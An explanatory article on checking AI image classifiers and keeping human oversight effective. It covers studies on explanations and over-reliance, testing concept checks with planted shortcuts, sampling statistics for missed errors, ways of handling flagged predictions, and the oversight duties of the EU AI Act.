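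In the blackjack study, which had 104 participants, concept explanations led people to follow even the faulty model more often. Agreement with it rose from 70% to 74%, while agreement with the normal model rose from 80% to 85%. However, participants' own accuracy improved with both models.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested explanations with 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 pictures with help from a plain AI system, and later the same pictures with help from one that named the features behind its diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, but 20 did worse. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may account for part of the gain.

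Explanations that argue for an answer seem riskier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an explanation written by a language model trusted and accepted its answers more and were worse at detecting its errors. A tool that only helped people find relevant information made them rely on the model less.

The closest test of a "passed" mark is in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), in which 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither statement had much effect on trust. News that the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more. The median investment was higher with the proven adviser, but this difference is reported only descriptively, and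 the amounts in the abstract are inconsistent.

These seals covered a whole system, and a mark on each prediction might influence people more because they would see it constantly. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university students who used AI-written study materials with a label showing that an expert had checked them. The students relied on the label instead of checking the material themselves, and trusted it because they knew the tutor behind it. The paper warns that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checking has become superficial, for example when the material grows faster than the time for review.

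### Testing the check itself

The most direct test is to plant a shortcut in a copy of the model, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags, and confirm that the copy relies on it. The check should flag predictions that depend on the shortcut. If it passes 20 of 100 such predictions, its missed-error rate for that shortcut is about 20%.

That figure applies only to the shortcut tested. In those experiments, TCAV found the tags but missed a blurred background, so the model's owner should plant several kinds of shortcut. Some should be missing from the concept list, because real shortcuts are often missing from it too.

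The randomisation test used on saliency maps also works for a concept check. If coverage hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones, the check isn't measuring what the model learned. The owner should run this test once with the original detectors and once with detectors retrained on the random model. If the retrained detectors are still fairly accurate, detector accuracy is poor evidence that the trained model uses the concept.

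### Reviewing a sample of passed predictions

Planted faults can't reveal how many real faults pass. For that, people have to review a random sample of passed predictions. If the true share of faults is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no faults in 300 cases, the owner can be 95% confident that the fault rate is at most about 1%. If they find one fault, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

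A 1% limit would still allow about 9,400 faults among the 942,500 passed predictions in the opening example. The actual number was 2,000, or 0.21%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would have a 53% chance of containing no faults. Reviewers would need to check about 1,400 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take about nine hours at 22 seconds each.

Reviewers can also estimate the missed-error rate from the sample and a review of the flags. If they find three faults among 1,400 passed predictions, about 2,000 of all passed predictions are probably faulty. With 8,000 correct flags, the missed-error rate is about 20% (2,000 of 10,000). Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 42%.

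These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only half, the 1% limit becomes 2%. Adding known faults to the sample, without telling reviewers which they are, shows how many they miss. Reviewers can't tell from a photograph alone whether the model relied on the snow, so they may also need to see how the prediction changes when someone edits the picture.

The sample has to be random, not limited to difficult pictures, because Agarwal and colleagues found that difficulty was a poor guide to bad reasons. In a benchmark that divides animal pictures into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy, the background caused 6.2% of CLIP's errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard one. The owner should also sample rare classes separately, and should repeat the review regularly because a sample from July is weak evidence about predictions on snowy winter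 pictures.

### What to do with a flag

The simplest response to a flagged prediction is to withhold it. This works if a missing answer does little harm, but it can distort the results. If the check flags rare species more often than common ones, leaving out the flagged pictures makes the rare species look rarer than they are.

The owner can also fall back on a safer answer, such as "animal" instead of "wolf", or on another model. A fallback model trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes, so the owner should test it on flagged cases before relying on it.

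The third option is to refer the prediction to a person. Reviewing the 57,500 flags in the opening example would take about 350 hours at 22 seconds each, and reviewers would see about six false alarms for every real fault. They may start to dismiss the flags, since people learn to ignore a warning system that often raises false alarms. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a human checkpoint gives only the appearance of oversight if people click through it.

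People may also repeat the model's mistake. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong. Reviewers should therefore give their own answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Some cases will remain hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

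Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An automated check could help overseers detect anomalies but could not replace them, because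 the Act gives the task to people. The Act does not generally require a person to review every output, so an owner could use a check to choose which predictions people review, provided that people can still question and overrule the predictions that pass.
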